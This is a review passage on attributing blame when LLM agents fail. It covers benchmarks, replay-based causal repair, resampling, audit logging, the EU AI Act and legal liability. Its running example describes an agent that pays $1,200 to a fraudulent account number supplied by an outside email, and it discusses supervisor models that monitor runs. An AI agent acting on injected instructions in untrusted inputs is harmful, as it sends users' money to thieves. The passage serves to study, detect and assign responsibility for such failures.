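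The three sets all belong to Naagarajan and Streif's own benchmark. On Who&When, the best rule that uses only position is right 12–16% of the time. Even so, language models at first scored only 9% on one part of it, where always naming the last step scores 12%. Naagarajan and Streif therefore want researchers to report each method's gain over the best position rule. Several published systems still clearly beat that rule.

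In version B, the replay method would identify the payment as the step at fault, because the agent can't get the money back. The overseer already knew the payment did the damage, but she would still have to find out why the agent chose 9083.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) produced 12,326 failed runs with known faulty steps, each by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting one error. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in this benchmark that can reveal the faulty step. On another benchmark, AFTraj, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple program that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but did better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones. Success at finding inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can explain natural failures.

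### Several valid answers

A single correct label may not exist. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026), three experts were asked to mark every faulty step in 289 failed runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how to do the task. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will find a mistake earlier than one who accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code.

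In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them, and score a model by how well its ranking matches. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for random answers. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. That is plausible, but a step that only one expert marked could also be that expert's mistake. The experts wrote what the agent should have done at each faulty step, so one could test their corrections by running them.

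*DeFA* (2026) notes that even some failures in *Who&When Pro* have more than one acceptable answer. Version B also has several, because the agent could have prevented the loss by skipping the email, comparing the account number in it with the directory, or asking the user which number was right.

### Replaying a failure with one action changed

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, dispense with labels and score a diagnosis by whether it works. Their agents do back-office jobs for a simulated online shop, such as calculating compensation for late deliveries. A diagnosing model reads the log of a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The test then goes as follows:

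1. The system restores the state just before that step by repeating all the earlier actions, and checks that every result is identical to the original one.
2. It carries out the replacement action instead of the agent's own.
3. The same agent continues by itself. The system repeats this five times and counts how often the task succeeds.
4. As a placebo, the system does the same with the agent's original action.
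5. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

The placebo matters because agents behave differently from one run to the next. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without correcting anything, 27.7% of the attempts succeeded. Without a placebo, such successes would have looked like evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

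In one run of 44 steps, the agent's email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models proposed a corrected email at step 43. With each of seven of these emails, the agent succeeded in five out of five runs, compared with one out of five for the placebo, which gives a causal repair of 80 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent then failed every time, compared with three successes in five placebo runs, which gives a causal repair of −60 points.

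The benchmark has 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely escaped when restarted. Of 13 models, Grok 4.7 did best, with a causal repair of 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order isn't a reliable ranking. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4, enough for fourth place. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, probably because some runs contain several independent mistakes and the test allows only one correction.

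The last-step shortcut doesn't work here. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 when it had to intervene at the final step. (Canale and Soulis overstate the 67–96% by describing it as a finding about existing benchmarks in general.) Agreement with other models isn't a good substitute for a replay either. If models had been scored on how often they chose the same step as most others, GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first instead of eighth.

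Canale and Soulis stress that a successful repair doesn't identify the original mistake. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and correcting the refund are both valid repairs. In version B, a diagnosing model could replace the final call with pay(4471, 1200), or replace the step that opens the email with a second look at the directory. Either change would probably get the money to Acme, so the overseer would know two ways to prevent the loss but not which one should have been used.

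A second test has more bearing on whether a supervisor could have stopped a failure. The supervising model watches a run step by step, without being told how it will end, and may replace one irreversible action before it happens. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs were worth 30.6 points in this role, 14.5 fewer than when it diagnosed the same runs afterwards. The other three models tested in both roles showed no significant difference between them. For at least some models, a good explanation after a failure is therefore poor evidence that the same model would have caught the error in time. This is also a reason to be cautious about blaming a human supervisor who missed the error.

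All of these results come from one simulated business and from small agents, one of which was responsible for 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, but none recurred reliably enough to use.

### Resampling a decision

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers a wider choice of changes. An investigator can have the model make a decision again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation, or switch to another model. After each change, the investigator runs the agent forward many times and measures the effect as the difference in how often the outcome is bad.

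Shah's basic test is to rerun a decision, but this can make an earlier decision look just as important even if it had nothing to do with the choice of account. Suppose the agent always opens version B's email and then pays 9083 half the time. If the overseer reruns the payment decision, half the runs end well. Half also end well if she reruns the earlier decision to open the invoice, because the agent then has to choose an account again. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which rerunning the decision still makes a clear difference, here the payment, and calls it the point of commitment.

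This test can miss an email that always succeeds. It measures how much was left to chance at each step, so if the agent always reads the email and then always pays account 9083, having the model repeat any of its decisions makes no difference. To detect the email's influence, the overseer has to replace the tool's result and decide what to replace it with. An empty mailbox would show what happens without the email, whereas an email with the amount but no account number would isolate the effect of 9083. NeuroTaint makes a similar substitution but asks a language model to predict the outcome instead of running the agent.

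Shah uses Shapley values to divide blame when a failure requires two mistakes together. Correcting either mistake would prevent the failure, so each looks fully responsible. In a small simulated example with a known correct answer, the method gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step about 0. The total was 0.909, compared with the true value of 0.91. Shah validated the method only on simulated examples and leaves tools with real side effects out of scope. Replaying the payment would need a simulated bank.

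### When a replay is good enough as evidence

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes a standard of proof for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Anyone making such a claim should restore the agent to the relevant point in its history, change only the suspected cause and run on, or use an estimation method that has been checked against such reruns. They should also measure how closely an unchanged replay matches the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that existing replay methods, including Shah's, don't report this measurement. Canale and Soulis's check on every restored result covers part of it.

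An experiment by Pakhomov and Nijkamp shows why the measurement is needed. They took snapshots of 24 states in an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, and ran a fixed program from each snapshot with no language model involved. Five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the snapshots included it, every replay matched.

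So an overseer who checked only that her replays agreed with each other could be wrong about all of them. In this experiment the differences never changed the final outcome, but nobody has measured how much they would affect an agent that uses a language model. A model that runs on a provider's servers adds more differences, because its output can vary even at the lowest temperature. The overseer can't expect to reproduce such a run exactly, so she can only compare how often each outcome occurs with and without the change.

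Pakhomov and Nijkamp also suggest keeping the text the same and changing only its stated source. In an experiment they cite, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared among their own thoughts. For version B, one could test whether the agent would still pay 9083 if the harness clearly marked the email as coming from outside the company. If it wouldn't, the missing mark is a cause of the loss, and the developers of the harness could have added one.

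### What an auditor needs

Who must answer for the payment is a question about people and organizations. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish accountability from auditability. A system is accountable if an auditor can determine whether it followed the rules and who was responsible for any violation. It is auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make that possible. They list five things the evidence has to establish:

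- what the agent did, including the arguments and results of its calls
- the context, including retries, blocked attempts and approvals
- whether the action complied with a stated policy
- who or what was responsible, along the whole chain from the user to the outside service
- whether anyone could have altered the record

They allow three answers to the question about policy: the action complied, it violated the policy, or the record is insufficient to tell. They prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field the policy needs, the answer is always the third, however much else the log contains. Suppose the company's policy is that account numbers must come from the vendor directory. An ordinary log has the call pay(9083, 1200) but no field for the source of each argument, so a program can't decide whether the call complied. Enforcing this policy after the fact therefore requires provenance.

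Nian and colleagues describe a program that records every tool call before it runs and protects the record with hashes and signatures. It adds about 8 milliseconds to each call. However, the record identifies the component that made the call but not the chain of requests behind it. If a main agent had passed the email's account number to a separate payment agent, the record would identify only the payment agent. Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a deployed system, and all their evidence comes from their own tools.

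The European Union's AI Act requires some of this record-keeping. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply these systems and the organizations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

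These duties help only modestly in investigating the payment. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but probably not paying a company's suppliers. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system, but Article 12 doesn't generally require a record of which inputs an output depended on. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must include the input data that led to a match.

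### What a record can prove about each party

Even a complete provenance record, with replays to back it up, would establish only part of what a court or an insurer needs to know about version B:

| Party | What the record and replays can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| User | What the user asked for, and what the screen displayed if the user approved the payment | Whether a careful person would have noticed the new account |
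| Company that runs the agent | That its harness let an outside email supply an account number, and that no rule stopped the call | Whether it should have required a second source or a phone call |
| Developer of the model | That the model had both account numbers in its context and output 9083, and how often it does so | Whether that error rate is acceptable in a model sold for this kind of work |
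| Providers of the tools | That the directory returned 4471, and whether the email tool marked the sender as external | What the providers had promised, and how current the directory had to be |
| Sender of the email | That 9083 appeared in this email and nowhere else in the agent's inputs | Who really wrote it, and whether that person meant to deceive |

The last row mostly requires more evidence. A thief may have taken over Acme's real email account, and the sender's address would then point to the wrong person. The record also doesn't show intent, because an honest typing error in an account number would leave the same provenance as fraud.

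The other rows depend on a standard of care, the level of caution that the law or a contract expects from someone in that position. For example, the company answers that the user approved the payment, but missing the problem isn't strong evidence that the user was careless. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, people accepted nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the most informative screen.

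American courts sometimes judge a precaution by comparing its cost with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose that phoning Acme to confirm a new account costs $5 of a clerk's time. If one in a hundred emails announcing a new account is fraudulent, skipping the call on a $1,200 bill loses an average of $12, and the company should have phoned. If the figure is one in a thousand, the average loss is $1.20 and skipping the call looks reasonable. The provenance of this one payment doesn't include the fraud rate, but the company could estimate it from the records of many payments if it also recorded which new accounts turned out to be genuine.
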